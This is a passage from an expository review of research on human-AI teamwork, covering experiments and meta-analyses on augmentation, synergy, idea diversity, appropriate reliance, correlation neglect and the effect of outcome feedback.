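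Westby and Riedl (2022), in *Collective Intelligence in Human-AI Teams*, tried to directly measure how well team members keep track of what their teammates know. Despite the title, no AI took part in the teamwork. The researchers used data from 29 teams of five people, who had five minutes to solve an imaginary art theft by text chat. Each team had six clues. Everyone received one of them, and each member also received another that no teammate had. The combined clues made the right answer obvious, but groups often fail at such tasks because they discuss what everyone already knows.

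Afterwards, Westby and Riedl created a simulated agent for each person, which processed the messages that the person had sent and received. The agent estimated what its own person believed and, separately, what each teammate in contact with that person believed. It then combined these estimates for each suspect:

final belief ∝ own belief × (teammate 1's belief)^α × (teammate 2's belief)^α × …

The number α represents theory of mind. When α is 0, the agent ignores the teammates, and when α is 1, it gives each teammate's belief as much weight as its own person's.

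The real people named the right culprit 66% of the time. The most accurate version of the agent, with an α of .95, was right 77% of the time from the same messages, so the chats contained information that people had failed to use. The version that agreed most often with people's answers had an α of .45, which suggests that people give their teammates' knowledge too little weight. But the version with the best statistical fit to people's decisions had an α of .95, so the evidence for this is mixed.

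The researchers then simulated interventions by the agents, since an AI could notice when one member knows something that a teammate doesn't. Accuracy rose from 77% to 82%, compared with 79% with random interventions. Only the simulated agents' accuracy improved, and no person received a prompt, so the rise from 66% to 82% does not estimate how much an AI would help a real team, whose members might ignore it.

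The measure of theory of mind is better grounded, because it comes from real conversations. After only the first quarter of a team's messages, it explained about 8% of the variation in final team performance, compared with about 3% for the Reading the Mind in the Eyes test in earlier research. This result is fragile because it comes from only 29 teams. Taken as a simple correlation, 8% corresponds to an r of .28, with a 95% confidence interval from about −.10 to .59. Another version explained 51%, but it also used people's decisions, and team performance is calculated from those same decisions.

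### Individuals and pairs at Procter & Gamble

Dell'Acqua and colleagues ran one of the largest experiments in which people worked with a real AI, using 791 employees of the consumer goods company Procter & Gamble. They randomly assigned participants to work alone or in a pair, with or without an AI tool. Each pair had one person from research and development and one from the commercial side. In a one-day online workshop, participants developed a product idea for a real need of their own business unit. Experts who didn't know which condition each solution came from then rated the solutions from 1 to 10.

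| Condition | Solutions | Quality compared with individuals without AI | Share in the top 10% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Individual without AI | 154 | – | 5.8% |
| Pair without AI | 115 | +0.24 SD | 9.5% |
| Individual with AI | 155 | +0.37 SD | 7.7% |
| Pair with AI | 126 | +0.39 SD | 15.0% |

People who worked alone gained clearly from the AI, while pairs gained 0.15 standard deviations, which is not statistically significant (p = .24). Pairs with AI produced the largest share of top solutions. Their advantage over individuals without AI was significant, but their advantages over pairs without AI (p = .19) and individuals with AI (p = .06) were not. The experiment therefore doesn't show whether an existing human team improves when an AI joins it.

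Adding a second person improved solutions by 0.24 standard deviations without AI but only 0.02 with it. Dell'Acqua and colleagues take this as a sign that the AI can stand in for a colleague. They suggest that about 60% of the gain for individuals came from functions a teammate would otherwise provide, though they call that estimate indicative. Another possible explanation is that individuals and pairs submitted much the same AI text. The AI wrote more than 75% of the sentences in many solutions and none in others. The study had no AI-alone condition, so nobody can calculate synergy or say how much people improved on the AI's drafts. Such wide variation in how much AI text people kept could also produce a misleading c factor.

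Each participant or pair wrote down five ideas before choosing one to develop. The AI improved the average idea, but people who used it were worse at recognising their best one. Pairs without AI picked the highest-rated of their five ideas about 50% of the time, compared with about 37% for people with AI and 20% for random choice. The final solutions were still better with AI because the ideas to choose from were better.

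### Human pairs and human-AI pairs

To show whether an AI does a teammate's job as well as a human would, a study has to compare people working with an AI to people working with a human partner, rather than to people working alone. Ju and Aral (2025), in *Collaborating with AI Agents*, did this with 2,234 people: 976 worked in human pairs, and the other 1,258 were the same people who worked with the agents of varying personality. Everyone had 40 minutes to create ads for a think tank's annual report in a shared online workspace. The agent ran on GPT-4o and could chat, edit text and choose or generate images, just as a human partner could, but only people could submit ads.

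People with an AI partner submitted 50% more ads per person than people with a human partner. A person with the AI submitted about 5.8 ads and a human pair about 7.7, so the human pair still produced more in total. Part of the per-person difference may come from the rule that both members of a human pair had to confirm each submission. Ju and Aral also had no group of people working alone, so they couldn't measure augmentation, and some of the gap may arise because working with another person lowers each person's output.

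On a seven-point scale, raters scored the text of the human-AI ads 0.32 points higher and the images 0.14 points lower. When Ju and Aral ran about 2,000 of the ads on the social network X, where users saw them 4.9 million times, the two kinds of team had similar click rates and costs per click. An AI that helps with text and hurts with images would also make scores on the two kinds of work less correlated, which would weaken the evidence for a single general factor in a factor analysis.

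People with an AI partner also worked differently, sending 56% more messages and making 73% fewer direct edits to the text than people in human pairs. People who sent more social and emotional messages tended to produce more ads in human pairs, but lower-quality work with an AI partner. These are correlations, and people who chat with an AI may differ in other ways from those who give it instructions. But they are a reason not to assume that the predictors of c in human groups will work when one member is an AI.

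An AI member can also affect a group through what people believe about it. *Perception of an AI Teammate in an Embodied Control Task Affects Team Performance* (2025) reports that teams with a supposed AI member did worse on a joint control task than all-human teams, although a human expert was secretly controlling the "AI". The difference appeared only when the task was hard. *The Social Blindspot in Human-AI Collaboration* (2025) reports on groups of three in which some members were AI personas. The AI members did not significantly affect how much individuals improved on creative and ethical tasks. On an analytical task, however, people in groups with one contrarian AI improved by 0.85 standard deviations more than people in all-human groups.

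### Better work from each person, fewer ideas from everyone

Ju and Aral also measured how similar the ads were. They used a model to turn each ad's text into a list of numbers that represents its meaning, then calculated how far each text was from the average for its condition. The human-AI ads clustered more tightly around their average than the ads from human pairs, even though the researchers had randomly varied the agents' personalities. People who left more of the writing to the AI got better text, and their ads were also closer to the typical one.

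Dell'Acqua and colleagues found the same kind of narrowing at Procter & Gamble, where solutions made with AI were more alike in meaning, although the gap in quality between a participant's best and worst ideas did not shrink. Without AI, people from research and development proposed more technical solutions than their commercial colleagues, but with AI that difference disappeared. A more balanced proposal may be an improvement for an employee working alone, but a manager who consults both departments because they think differently would gain less from doing so.

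In *Q&A*, McAuliffe (2026) interviews two of the researchers behind a Penn State University experiment that compared 68 human pairs with 72 people working with an AI chatbot. Partners took turns at creative writing and at thinking of unusual uses for everyday objects, such as a brick or a fork. The human-AI pairs came up with about 12 uses per object and the human pairs with about 10. The AI's ideas also seemed more original, but they were about 13 words long, compared with three for people's ideas, and the advantage disappeared once the researchers accounted for length. The human pairs' ideas were more varied, and this lead grew as they went on.

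This experiment helps to explain why human-AI pairs produce less varied ideas. When the researchers looked at the people's ideas separately, they found a narrower range among those whose partner was an AI. The pairs' ideas were therefore not alike only because the same chatbot supplied half of them. One of the researchers, Clin Lai, suggests that people may have been less engaged when working with an AI, though the team regards this as only one possible interpretation.

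Whether the narrowing matters depends on what the ideas are for. If a hundred employees each need a decent proposal for a different client, the company benefits from every improvement and loses little when the proposals are similar. If it wants the single best idea out of a hundred, variety matters. When ideas are independent and their quality follows a bell curve, the best of 100 is on average about 2.5 standard deviations above the mean. Suppose AI raises every idea by 0.37 standard deviations, as it did for individuals at Procter & Gamble, but makes the ideas so similar that the hundred are equivalent to only 20 independent ones. The best of 20 is on average about 1.9 standard deviations above the mean, and AI raises that to 2.2, so the company's best idea is worse even though every employee's work has improved. In this example, AI improves the best idea only if the hundred proposals are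 equivalent to at least about 40 independent ones.

No experiment has yet measured how many independent ideas a set of AI-assisted proposals amounts to, and proposals with similar wording may still differ in the detail that makes a product succeed. But researchers can't detect the loss of variety from one team's joint score, because each team's work may be excellent when judged alone. They have to compare the teams' outputs with one another.

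## How much can a person and an AI gain from each other?

When a person and an AI answer the same questions, how much they can gain from each other depends on which questions each gets right, as well as how many, because neither can correct a mistake that both make.

Suppose a person and an AI separately answer 100 two-choice questions. The person gets 55 right and the AI gets 73. These scores match the hotel-review experiment, but the split into four rows is hypothetical.

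| Who is right | Questions |
|---|---|
| Both | 45 |
| Only the person | 10 |
| Only the AI | 28 |
| Neither | 17 |

The selection ceiling is the score of a pair that always chooses the right answer when either partner has it. Here it is 45 + 10 + 28, or 83. Augmentation can therefore reach 28 points, but synergy can't exceed 10, because the person can add to the AI's score only on the ten questions that the person gets right and the AI gets wrong.

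The partners disagree on 38 questions. A pair that always follows the AI gets 28 of them right and scores 73. To show synergy, a pair that only chooses between the two answers has to get at least 29 of the 38 right (more than 74%) and keep all 45 answers that both partners had right. Choosing by coin toss would get 19 right on average, for a score of 64. The hotel-review pairs scored 69, which in this table means getting 24 of the 38 right, or 63%, so they would have chosen correctly most of the time but still scored lower than the AI.

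A better AI can make synergy harder to achieve. If a new model also learned to answer eight of the ten questions that only the person had right, it would be right in 28 of the remaining 30 disagreements (93%). The pair would then have to get more than 28 of them right to outperform the AI alone.

### Relying on the AI at the right times

Researchers use the term appropriate reliance for accepting an AI's advice when it is right and rejecting it when it is wrong. Raees and Papangelis (2026), in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, reviewed 22 studies that measured it. Ten of these used a pair of measures that Schemmer and colleagues had introduced in 2023, or one of the two. The person answers first, sees the AI's answer and then gives a final one. In the form that *Knowing About Knowing* (2023) uses, the measures are:

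- Relative AI reliance (RAIR) = the share of cases in which the person switches to the AI's answer, out of those where the person was wrong and the AI right
- Relative self-reliance (RSR) = the share of cases in which the person keeps their own answer, out of those where the person was right and the AI wrong

For the 100 questions, and assuming that the pair keeps every answer on which the partners agree,

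joint score = 45 + 28 × RAIR + 10 × RSR

Someone who always follows the AI has a RAIR of 1 and an RSR of 0. Synergy requires the person to gain more correct answers by rejecting bad advice than they lose by rejecting good advice, so 10 × RSR must exceed 28 × (1 − RAIR). Even a person who rejects all the bad advice must accept more than 64% of the good advice, and someone who rejects half the bad advice must accept more than 82%. With both measures at 80%, the joint score is 75.4 and the pair shows synergy. At 70%, the score is 71.6 and the pair does worse than the AI alone.

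The measures also distinguish people who have the same joint score but catch different numbers of the AI's errors. For example, a person could score 69 with a RAIR of 86% and an RSR of 0%, or with a RAIR of 50% and an RSR of 100%.

In these studies, people have to commit to an answer before seeing the AI's, and they may then defend their own answer. Most people don't use a chatbot this way. Raees and Papangelis also note that 20 of the 22 studies used novices, often on tasks unrelated to their expertise, so the measured rates may not apply to professionals.

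### How overlapping errors lower the ceiling

In the table, the person and the AI are both wrong on 17 out of 100 questions, because questions that are hard for one tend to be hard for the other. If their errors were independent, both would be wrong on about 12 (45% × 27%), and the selection ceiling would be about 88. With the same solo scores, the ceiling could be as low as 73, if the person missed everything the AI missed, or as high as 100, if they never missed the same question.

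The general formula is

ceiling = 1 − (q_H × q_A + φ × √(p_H q_H p_A q_A))

where p is a partner's share of right answers, q is its share of wrong ones, and φ is the correlation between the two partners' errors. In the table, φ is about .22. Even this modest correlation reduces the largest possible synergy by a third, from 15 points to 10.

For *Bayesian modeling of human–AI complementarity* (2022), Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues had 145 people and five image-recognition networks sort 4,800 distorted pictures into 16 categories, such as bears, boats and ovens. They estimated that the underlying scores a person and a network gave to the possible labels correlated at about .4, compared with about .7 for two people or two networks. A person and a network could therefore gain more from each other than two people or two networks could. However, these were specialised image networks, and chatbots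 trained on human writing may share more of people's mistakes.

### When can a pair beat both its members?

People in this experiment made their judgements without seeing a network's answer. A statistical model then combined the separate judgements, so the results show what a very good decision-maker could achieve. A pair combined this way should do at least as well as its better member, so Steyvers and colleagues set a harder test than synergy. A human-machine pair had to beat both a pair of humans and a pair of machines.

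Let h and m be the strength of the human's and the machine's signal, meaning how far the right label stands out from the noise, and let ρ be the correlation for each kind of pair. The accuracy of a pair then rises with a quantity r:

- Human and machine: r² = (h² + m² − 2ρ_HM × hm) / (1 − ρ_HM²)
- Two humans: r² = 2h² / (1 + ρ_HH)
- Two machines: r² = 2m² / (1 + ρ_MM)

The mixed pair passes the test if its r is the largest. When h and m are equal, this only requires the human-machine correlation to be lower than the other two. When they differ, the weaker partner may add less than another of the stronger kind would. Suppose the correlations are .33 for mixed pairs, .62 for humans and .71 for machines, which are close to the estimates. The formulas then imply that the mixed pair passes only if the machine's signal is between 79% and 139% as strong as the human's. Steyvers and colleagues likewise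 found that mixed pairs did best only when the difference in accuracy fell within a relatively narrow range.

Confidence ratings improved the accuracy of the model that combined the person's and the network's answers. On the most distorted pictures, the model was right 64% of the time when given only the two answers, 69% when also given the person's confidence (low, medium or high), and 72% when given the network's confidence as well. Research led by Felipe Yáñez found that weighting judgements by confidence can help a human-AI team do better than either member alone, even when the AI is already better than people, according to the Max Planck Institute for Neurobiology of Behavior's *Human-AI Teams Make Better Decisions Than Superhuman Machines Alone*.

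In practice a person usually does the combining, and may do it badly. Donahue, Chouldechova and Kenthapadi (2022), in *Human-Algorithm Collaboration*, derived a condition for synergy in that situation. They divide cases into types, such as patients with clear or poor medical records. For each type, the human alone has an average error h, the algorithm has an average error a, and the final decision gives the human's judgement a weight w between 0 and 1. If H and A are the overall average errors and the algorithm is the better partner, the pair beats both when

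(H − A) × average of w < covariance of w and (a − h)

The left side is how much the team loses by giving weight to the weaker partner. The right side measures how well the weights match the partners' strengths, and it is large when the human gets more weight on the types of cases where the algorithm does comparatively badly.

In one example, a doctor grades the severity of a disease from 0 to 5 with an algorithm's help. There are two equally common types of patient, and errors are measured in grades.

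| | Doctor's error | Algorithm's error | Weight on doctor | Combined error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Type 1 | 1.15 | 0.20 | 25% | 0.44 |
| Type 2 | 0.35 | 0.80 | 75% | 0.46 |
| Average | 0.75 | 0.50 | 50% | 0.45 |

The added error is 0.25 × 0.5, or 0.125, and the covariance is 0.175, so the pair's error is 0.05 lower than the algorithm's. If the average errors and the weights stay the same but the partners' strengths differ less from one type to the other, the covariance falls to 0.10, and the combined error of 0.53 is worse than the algorithm's.

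The condition rules out synergy when the person gives the algorithm the same weight in every case, because the covariance is then zero. It also rules out synergy when one partner is at least as good as the other on every type of case.

In this model, synergy leaves Type 2 patients worse off than with the doctor alone, since the average error for them rises from 0.35 to 0.46. Donahue and colleagues prove that a pair with synergy can never improve on the unaided human for every type of case.

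### Answers that neither partner had

These proofs assume that the pair's error on each type of case lies between the two partners' errors. Real pairs can do better than either partner. If a doctor grades a patient 4, an algorithm gives a 2 and the correct grade is 3, averaging the two gives the right answer although both partners were wrong. In writing or programming, a person may supply a fact that turns the AI's failed attempt into a working solution.

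A pair that produces new answers can exceed the selection ceiling. Suppose the pair in the 100-question example solves five of the 17 questions that neither partner got right alone, and otherwise follows the AI. It scores 78, a synergy of 5 points, without any skill at choosing between answers. RAIR and RSR would not reflect any of this gain, because they exclude cases where both partners were initially wrong.

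*A Bayesian Framework for Human–AI Collaboration* (Amin, Bennouna and colleagues, 2026) gives a medical example in which two partners reach a conclusion that neither would reach alone. One person in a thousand has a disease. The doctor and the AI each flag 70% of the people who have it and 1% of those who don't. Because the disease is so rare, a patient with one flag has only a 6.5% chance of having it, which may be too low to justify treatment. If both partners flag the patient independently, the chance rises to 83.1%. The AI has to tell the doctor about its flag, because if it reported only its own conclusion, "don't treat", the doctor wouldn't know it had found a warning sign.

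A score above the ceiling doesn't prove such cooperation, because researchers calculate the ceiling from one set of answers, and both people and models can answer differently on another attempt. If each of the 17 missed questions had four options, guessing again at random would get about four right. Gains on questions that the AI rarely or never solves alone are better evidence. *Quantifying Human-AI Synergy* (Riedl and Weidmann, 2026) reports such gains for people who could converse with a chatbot.

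### When the AI repeats what the person already knows

The 83.1% figure is correct only if the two flags are independent. If the AI flagged the patient because of the same blood test that had worried the doctor, its flag would add no information, and the chance would still be 6.5%. A doctor who treated it as independent evidence would be far too confident, a mistake economists call correlation neglect.

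*AI-Assisted Classification under Correlation Neglect and Trust* (Kong, Lyu and colleagues, 2026) develops a mathematical model closely related to that of Amin and colleagues, and applies it to data from an earlier experiment. MIT publicised the research on 30 November 2026 in a press release carried by WebWire, *A new model helps AI and humans team up effectively*.

In the model, the person and the AI each see some of the available clues to a yes-or-no question. Each adds up the evidence, with positive numbers favouring yes and negative numbers favouring no. Overlap, λ, is the share of the AI's clues that the person already has. Trust, β, is the weight the person gives to the AI's evidence, where 1 means taking it at face value. A person who ignores the overlap completely decides by the sign of

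own evidence + β × AI's evidence

Imagine a radiologist deciding whether a patient has a fracture. A shadow on the scan counts +2 towards a fracture, and something the radiologist knows about the patient counts −3. The total is −1, so the radiologist correctly says no. An AI then reports the same shadow. If the radiologist treats the report as new evidence and adds another +2, the total becomes +1 and the diagnosis changes to a fracture, which is wrong even though the AI read the scan correctly.

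A stronger AI sees more clues. When most of them are clues the person already has, the person double-counts more evidence, and this can do more harm than the few new clues do good. The pair can be less accurate than the person alone only if λ > 1 − β/2. The paper's formulas give the following results for a person who is right 76.0% of the time alone and takes the AI at face value, when 90% of the AI's clues are familiar:

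| AI alone | Person with AI |
|---|---|
| 50.0% (no useful clues) | 76.0% |
| 64.7% | 75.1% |
| 73.7% | 76.0% |
| 76.0% | 76.6% |
| 77.2% | 76.9% |

A pair does worse with an AI that is right 65% of the time than with a useless one, but it improves again as the AI gets more accurate. Clues that both the person and the AI have are counted twice, which distorts the decision by giving those clues more weight than others. Once the AI has nearly all the person's clues, almost everything is counted twice, which inflates the person's confidence but rarely changes the answer.

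The harm in this example is less than one percentage point. In the paper's formulas, a pair that does worse than the person still does at least as well as the AI, and the harm grows with the AI's ability only up to a point. The press release overstates the paper's results by saying that, with high overlap and strong neglect, the team does worse than either partner would alone, and that the harm is greater if the AI is more capable.

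Lower trust can protect the person, because they give less weight to the repeated evidence. With a β of 0.5, the pair can do worse than the person alone only if more than 75% of the AI's clues are familiar, compared with 50% at full trust. But a person with low trust also makes less use of a strong AI, so the AI alone outperforms the pair sooner.

To estimate trust and overlap in real people, Kong and colleagues used ChatBench, a 2025 experiment in which online workers answered multiple-choice questions in mathematics, physics and moral reasoning. They first answered alone and rated their confidence, then consulted either GPT-4o or the weaker Llama-3.1-8b and answered again. The analysis covers 2,199 pairs of answers from 315 workers, all from conversations in which the AI recommended a definite answer. Accuracy rose from 61.2% when workers answered alone to 82.4% after they consulted the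 AI.

The main problem was that workers trusted the AI too little. The estimated β was 0.285, so they gave the AI's evidence about a quarter of the weight that would be rational under the model. Some of this gap may be an artefact of how Kong and colleagues measured that evidence. They used the AI's success rate on each question over about 50 attempts, but a worker saw only one conversation and couldn't know that rate.

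Workers with GPT-4o were right 85.1% of the time, compared with 88.4% for GPT-4o's own recommendations. With Llama, the figures were 79.5% and 78.7%, a difference too small to show which did better. Kong and colleagues conclude that GPT-4o would do better alone. However, they appear to have scored recommendations that the models made while talking to the workers, so the workers had already had some influence on them. Riedl and Weidmann report that the models scored lower when they answered ChatBench questions alone, with only 71% for GPT-4o and 39% for Llama. The samples differ, but compared with those scores, both kinds of pair would show synergy.

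Kong and colleagues also simulated a worker with better-calibrated trust, who chose between the worker's answer and the AI's based on the worker's stated confidence and the AI's success rate on the question. When the worker and GPT-4o disagreed, this rule followed GPT-4o about 92% of the time, compared with 70% for real workers, and raised accuracy from 85.1% to 87.7%. With Llama, the rule did 1.4 points worse than the real workers, probably because the workers could read Llama's reasoning and spot mistakes.

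The data show no sign of the harm that the press release warns about. Estimated overlap was 7% for GPT-4o and 13% for Llama, and about 20% in mathematics, the subject where it was highest. At the workers' level of trust, the AI could make their performance worse only if overlap exceeded 86%. The data are inconsistent with the assumption that workers ignored overlap completely, but don't show how much of it they noticed.

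Correlation neglect may still matter elsewhere. Amin and colleagues cite laboratory experiments in which people double-counted shared information, and a study that found similar results among radiologists. A radiologist and an AI looking at the same scan probably share much more evidence than a worker and a chatbot do on a physics question. To test the warning directly, researchers could vary how much of a person's evidence the AI repeats while keeping the AI's accuracy constant, and see whether joint scores fall.

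## Do human-AI teams usually beat their better member?

In the experiments that researchers have pooled so far, human-AI teams did clearly better on average than people alone, but worse than whichever member was better alone. The first large body of evidence came from a 2024 meta-analysis by Vaccaro and colleagues, who searched for experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. Of the 5,126 papers they found, they kept the 74 that reported scores for the human alone, the AI alone and the two together. Those papers described 106 experiments and supplied 370 effect sizes, since many experiments tested several conditions.

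Average augmentation was g = 0.64 (95% confidence interval 0.53 to 0.74). If scores follow a bell curve, a gain of that size puts the average person with AI ahead of about 74% of people without it. Average synergy was g = −0.23 (−0.39 to −0.07), which is conventionally considered a small loss. The synergy average stayed between −0.28 and −0.19 when any single experiment or paper was left out.

The measure may create a little of this loss. The baseline in each experiment is whichever partner scored higher, which depends partly on luck. Suppose people and an AI are equally good at a task, and 25 people do it alone. Their average will typically be about 0.2 standard deviations too high or too low, so taking the higher of the two scores raises the baseline by about 0.08 standard deviations on average. This bias nearly disappears when one partner is much better, so it is probably too small to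 explain the result.

### Type of task and the stronger partner

About 85% of the effect sizes came from decision tasks, in which people chose from a fixed set of options. Average synergy on these was −0.27 (−0.44 to −0.10). On creation tasks, such as writing text or making images, it was +0.19, but with only 34 effect sizes the interval ran from −0.09 to 0.48. Although the difference between the two kinds of task was significant, the gain on creation tasks was not, so the data don't establish that pairs usually show synergy on them.

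Synergy depended more on which partner was stronger. It averaged +0.46 (0.28 to 0.66) when people were better than the AI and −0.54 (−0.71 to −0.37) when the AI was better. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are better at a task are also better at judging when to trust the AI.

Another, simpler explanation is that the person usually made the final decision. People working with a stronger AI have to accept most of its good advice just to match it, while people who are better than the AI need only a few good corrections to beat their own solo performance. When the AI was stronger, augmentation was 0.74 and synergy was −0.54. The AI was therefore ahead of unaided people by roughly 1.3 standard deviations, and the pairs closed a little over half of that gap, though this is approximate because the two averages use different standard deviations. People could have made good use of the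 AI and still shown negative synergy.

A strong AI may also discourage people from correcting it. Campagner, Cabitza and Crupi (2026) call this a "dominance trap" in *When Do Humans and Machines Truly Complement Each Other* and report it in an analysis of seven clinical cases. They also found that synergy was still possible with some excessive trust in the AI if the human and the AI made sufficiently different errors.

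### A review carried out by AI agents

The 2024 meta-analysis covered mostly older kinds of AI, and its results varied with the year the studies were published. *Confirmation bias* (2025) points out that the studies from 2022–23 showed no overall synergy effect in either direction. Newer systems might therefore have ended the losses. Vaccaro and colleagues examined that possibility in *AutoAnalysis*, their October 2026 update, which covers only generative AI and leaves most of the reviewing to AI agents.

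The researchers set the inclusion rules in advance. An experiment had to appear in a peer-reviewed publication in English and report scores for humans alone and for humans working with AI, but a score for the AI alone was optional. They began with 1,759 records from two databases and twelve earlier reviews. For every paper that qualified, an agent looked up the works it cited and those that cited it, which produced 15,495 records. A screening agent running on OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol read the titles and abstracts and kept 2,403. A second agent, running on GPT-6 Astra, looked for the full papers, accepted 420, and extracted the averages, standard deviations and sample sizes. The agents repeat this cycle on a schedule, so the online results change as new papers appear.

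| | 2024 meta-analysis | October 2026 update |
|---|---|---|
| Type of AI | Mostly not generative | Generative only |
| Effect sizes for augmentation | 370 | 1,955 |
| Average augmentation (g) | 0.64 (0.53 to 0.74) | 0.53 (0.45 to 0.61) |
| Effect sizes for synergy | 370 | 171 |
| Average synergy (g) | −0.23 (−0.39 to −0.07) | −0.35 (−0.52 to −0.18) |

The two reviews share almost no studies, so the update is close to an independent replication. It provides no evidence that generative AI has removed the average loss. It also doesn't show that the loss has grown, since the two intervals for synergy overlap widely. Excluding 8 outliers from the 54 experiments that measured synergy shrank the average loss to −0.20, but it remained significant.

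The augmentation figure may be somewhat too high. Reported gains were larger in smaller experiments, which can happen when researchers don't publish disappointing results. However, a standard estimate of the number of unpublished studies of this kind was zero.

In the update, the strongest predictor of augmentation was again which partner was better alone. Pairs beat unaided people by a wide margin when the AI was stronger, but not when the person was stronger (p = .007 for the difference). This weakens one of the more hopeful results from 2024, that the earlier experiments showed synergy when the person was the better partner, because augmentation and synergy are the same quantity in that case.

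In the update, augmentation (p = .005) and synergy (p = .031) were higher when the person and the AI handled different parts of the work. The 2024 analysis included only three experiments that assigned separate subtasks in advance, with an average synergy of 0.22 (interval −0.42 to 0.87). The update also found more augmentation when the AI explained its answers (p = .002), whereas explanations made no significant difference in the 2024 analysis. Online crowdworkers gained less from AI than other participants did (p < .001).

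Vaccaro and colleagues call these comparisons exploratory. They analysed each feature separately, although the features overlap, and didn't correct for the number of comparisons. The p-value for dividing the work was .031, but the simplest correction requires a value below .025 for even two tests. Experimenters may also divide the work mainly on tasks that split easily, and pairs might do well on those tasks under other arrangements too.

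### Checking the agents' work

To check the agents' work, the researchers reviewed a sample of 30 papers at each stage. They also had Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1, a model from a different company, audit random samples of the same size. It agreed with 90% of the screening decisions and 83% of the decisions on full papers. The disagreements on full papers were cases where it couldn't open the text. It found no incorrect averages, standard deviations or sample sizes in the 30 papers whose data it checked.

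Finding no errors in 30 papers doesn't rule out errors in as many as 10% of all papers. Agreement between models is also weaker evidence if both tend to misread an experiment in the same way. If an agent wrongly rejects a paper, the search won't follow that paper's citations and may miss other papers. Vaccaro and colleagues acknowledge that larger independent audits are needed. But random extraction mistakes would be unlikely to produce a pattern so close to that of the earlier review conducted by people.

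### Did participants have a chance to learn?

Berger, Burton and colleagues (2026) reanalysed the 2024 data in *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy* and dispute what the average loss means. They argue that most of the experiments gave people little opportunity to learn how to use the AI. The typical study had one session, a median of 30 cases and no practice. Only 10 of the 74 studies had conditions with outcome feedback, in which participants find out the correct answer after making a decision.

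Participants who overrule the AI need feedback to learn whether that was the right decision. Feedback also lets them discover patterns in the AI's reliability, for example that it is reliable on long reviews and poor on short ones. Explanations could help them find these patterns by showing which features the AI relied on, but participants still need feedback to learn whether convincing explanations tend to accompany correct answers.

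Berger and colleagues estimated synergy for studies with different designs:

| Design | Effect sizes | Average synergy (g) | 95% credible interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| No feedback | 272 | −0.17 | −0.37 to 0.00 |
| Feedback | 98 | +0.12 | −0.28 to 0.34 |
| Explanations without feedback | 148 | −0.31 | −0.48 to −0.11 |
| Explanations with feedback | 24 | +0.30 | −0.18 to 0.48 |

A credible interval is the range that contains the true value with 95% probability, given the data and the statistical model. The intervals in the first two rows of the table overlap, and the estimated difference between the rows is 0.34 (−0.01 to 0.69). The Bayes factor for a difference is 2.36, so the data are 2.36 times as likely if feedback matters as if it doesn't. By convention, a Bayes factor below 3 is weak evidence.

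The evidence that feedback helps is stronger among studies with explanations, where the difference between having feedback and not having it is 0.60 (0.00 to 0.94), with a Bayes factor of 21. Among studies without explanations, feedback made no apparent difference (Bayes factor 0.59). The harm from explanations without feedback is clearer than the benefit from combining explanations with feedback, since the interval for the combination extends well below zero.

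The Max Planck Institute for Human Development's press release *Human learning is an underestimated factor in the success of human–AI teams* (2026) calls the earlier verdict "overly pessimistic". That is a stronger claim than these estimates support. Even with feedback, the average pair may have done no better than its better member. None of the 74 studies randomized which participants received feedback, so the studies that gave it may have differed in other ways that helped the pairs.

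One such difference is how evenly the researchers matched the partners. The 24 effect sizes with both explanations and feedback come from only four studies, according to the supplement by Berger and colleagues. *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts* (2020), by Gagan Bansal and colleagues, was the largest contributor to the full set of feedback studies. Its participants judged reviews of beer and Amazon products and answered questions from a law school admission test. The researchers deliberately chose test items on which the AI was about as accurate as people. Synergy is easier to achieve when neither partner is much more accurate than the other, so the even match could account for some of the apparent benefit of feedback.

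Berger and colleagues checked for other explanations by adding each of the features from the 2024 review to the analysis in turn, and the result for feedback stayed in the same direction. But the feature for relative ability records only which partner was better, so it can't fully correct for how close the two were in ability.

### A direct test of feedback and explanations

*Impact of Model Interpretability and Outcome Feedback on Trust in AI* (Ahn, Almaatouq and colleagues, 2024) reports two experiments of the kind that the reanalysis lacked, with a total of 1,511 online participants. Participants read about couples who had met at a speed-dating event, and estimated how likely each couple was to want a second date. They first judged 12 couples alone, then revised their estimates after seeing an AI's prediction. The researchers randomly assigned participants to receive outcome feedback or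 not, and to see no explanation, a chart of which factors influenced the AI's predictions in general, or a chart for the particular couple.

Feedback reduced people's errors by about 0.16 standard deviations in the first experiment (interval 0.06 to 0.27). In the second, the estimated reduction was about 0.05 (−0.06 to 0.17). Explanations did not significantly improve accuracy in either experiment, and combining them with feedback had no significant extra effect. This is evidence against the most striking pattern in the reanalysis.

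Feedback raised trust in the AI much more reliably than it raised accuracy. It also made people's reactions more extreme. With feedback, people moved past the AI's prediction in 21% of cases, up from 8%, and away from it in 7%, up from 3%. Ahn and colleagues found that people tended to contradict the AI when trusting it had made an earlier answer worse.

The experiment was a difficult setting for learning, however. Twelve couples are few to learn from, and one outcome is weak evidence of a forecast's quality. If the AI gives a couple a 70% chance of a second date and they decline, the forecast may still have been sound. Berger and colleagues expect feedback to help when it is accurate and prompt and when people can see features that predict the answer. In three of the older datasets, they found that participants learned to follow a better AI when they could see such features, but not otherwise.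 A later section covers whether feedback helps people who check an AI's work.

### Experiments without an AI-alone score

Only 54 of the 451 experiments in the 2026 update measured the AI alone. Many experimenters just want to know whether a tool helps its users. For open-ended work with a chatbot, it is also unclear what the AI-alone score should be, because it depends on who writes the prompt and whether the model gets a second attempt. In ChatBench, whether the pairs appeared to show synergy depended on whether the AI-alone score came from GPT-4o working by itself or from its recommendations to users.

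Leaving out the AI-alone score can change the practical lesson of an experiment. *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI* describes a 2024 trial in which 50 physicians worked through written cases. Those who had a language model scored a median of 76%, compared with 74% for those using conventional resources. The model alone scored 16 points higher than the physicians without it, so the physicians who had access to it scored roughly 14 points below the model alone. The model evidently had plenty to offer on these cases, but the physicians made little use of it. A hospital that saw only the two physician scores might conclude that the model had little to offer.

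The experiments that report all three scores may not be typical. Researchers can score an AI alone most easily on self-contained tasks with clear right answers, where a human partner has less to add. The 2024 review also had to exclude any task that a person or an AI couldn't do alone, though a pair might be most valuable on those tasks. The average loss therefore describes work that an AI can attempt from start to finish, and it may understate how well teams do on other work.

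### Why the average can't decide for a particular team

Synergy was −4 points in the hotel review experiment and +9 in the bird experiment, although both used the same interface and pool of workers. The average, +2.5, would mislead anyone planning to use AI for either task.

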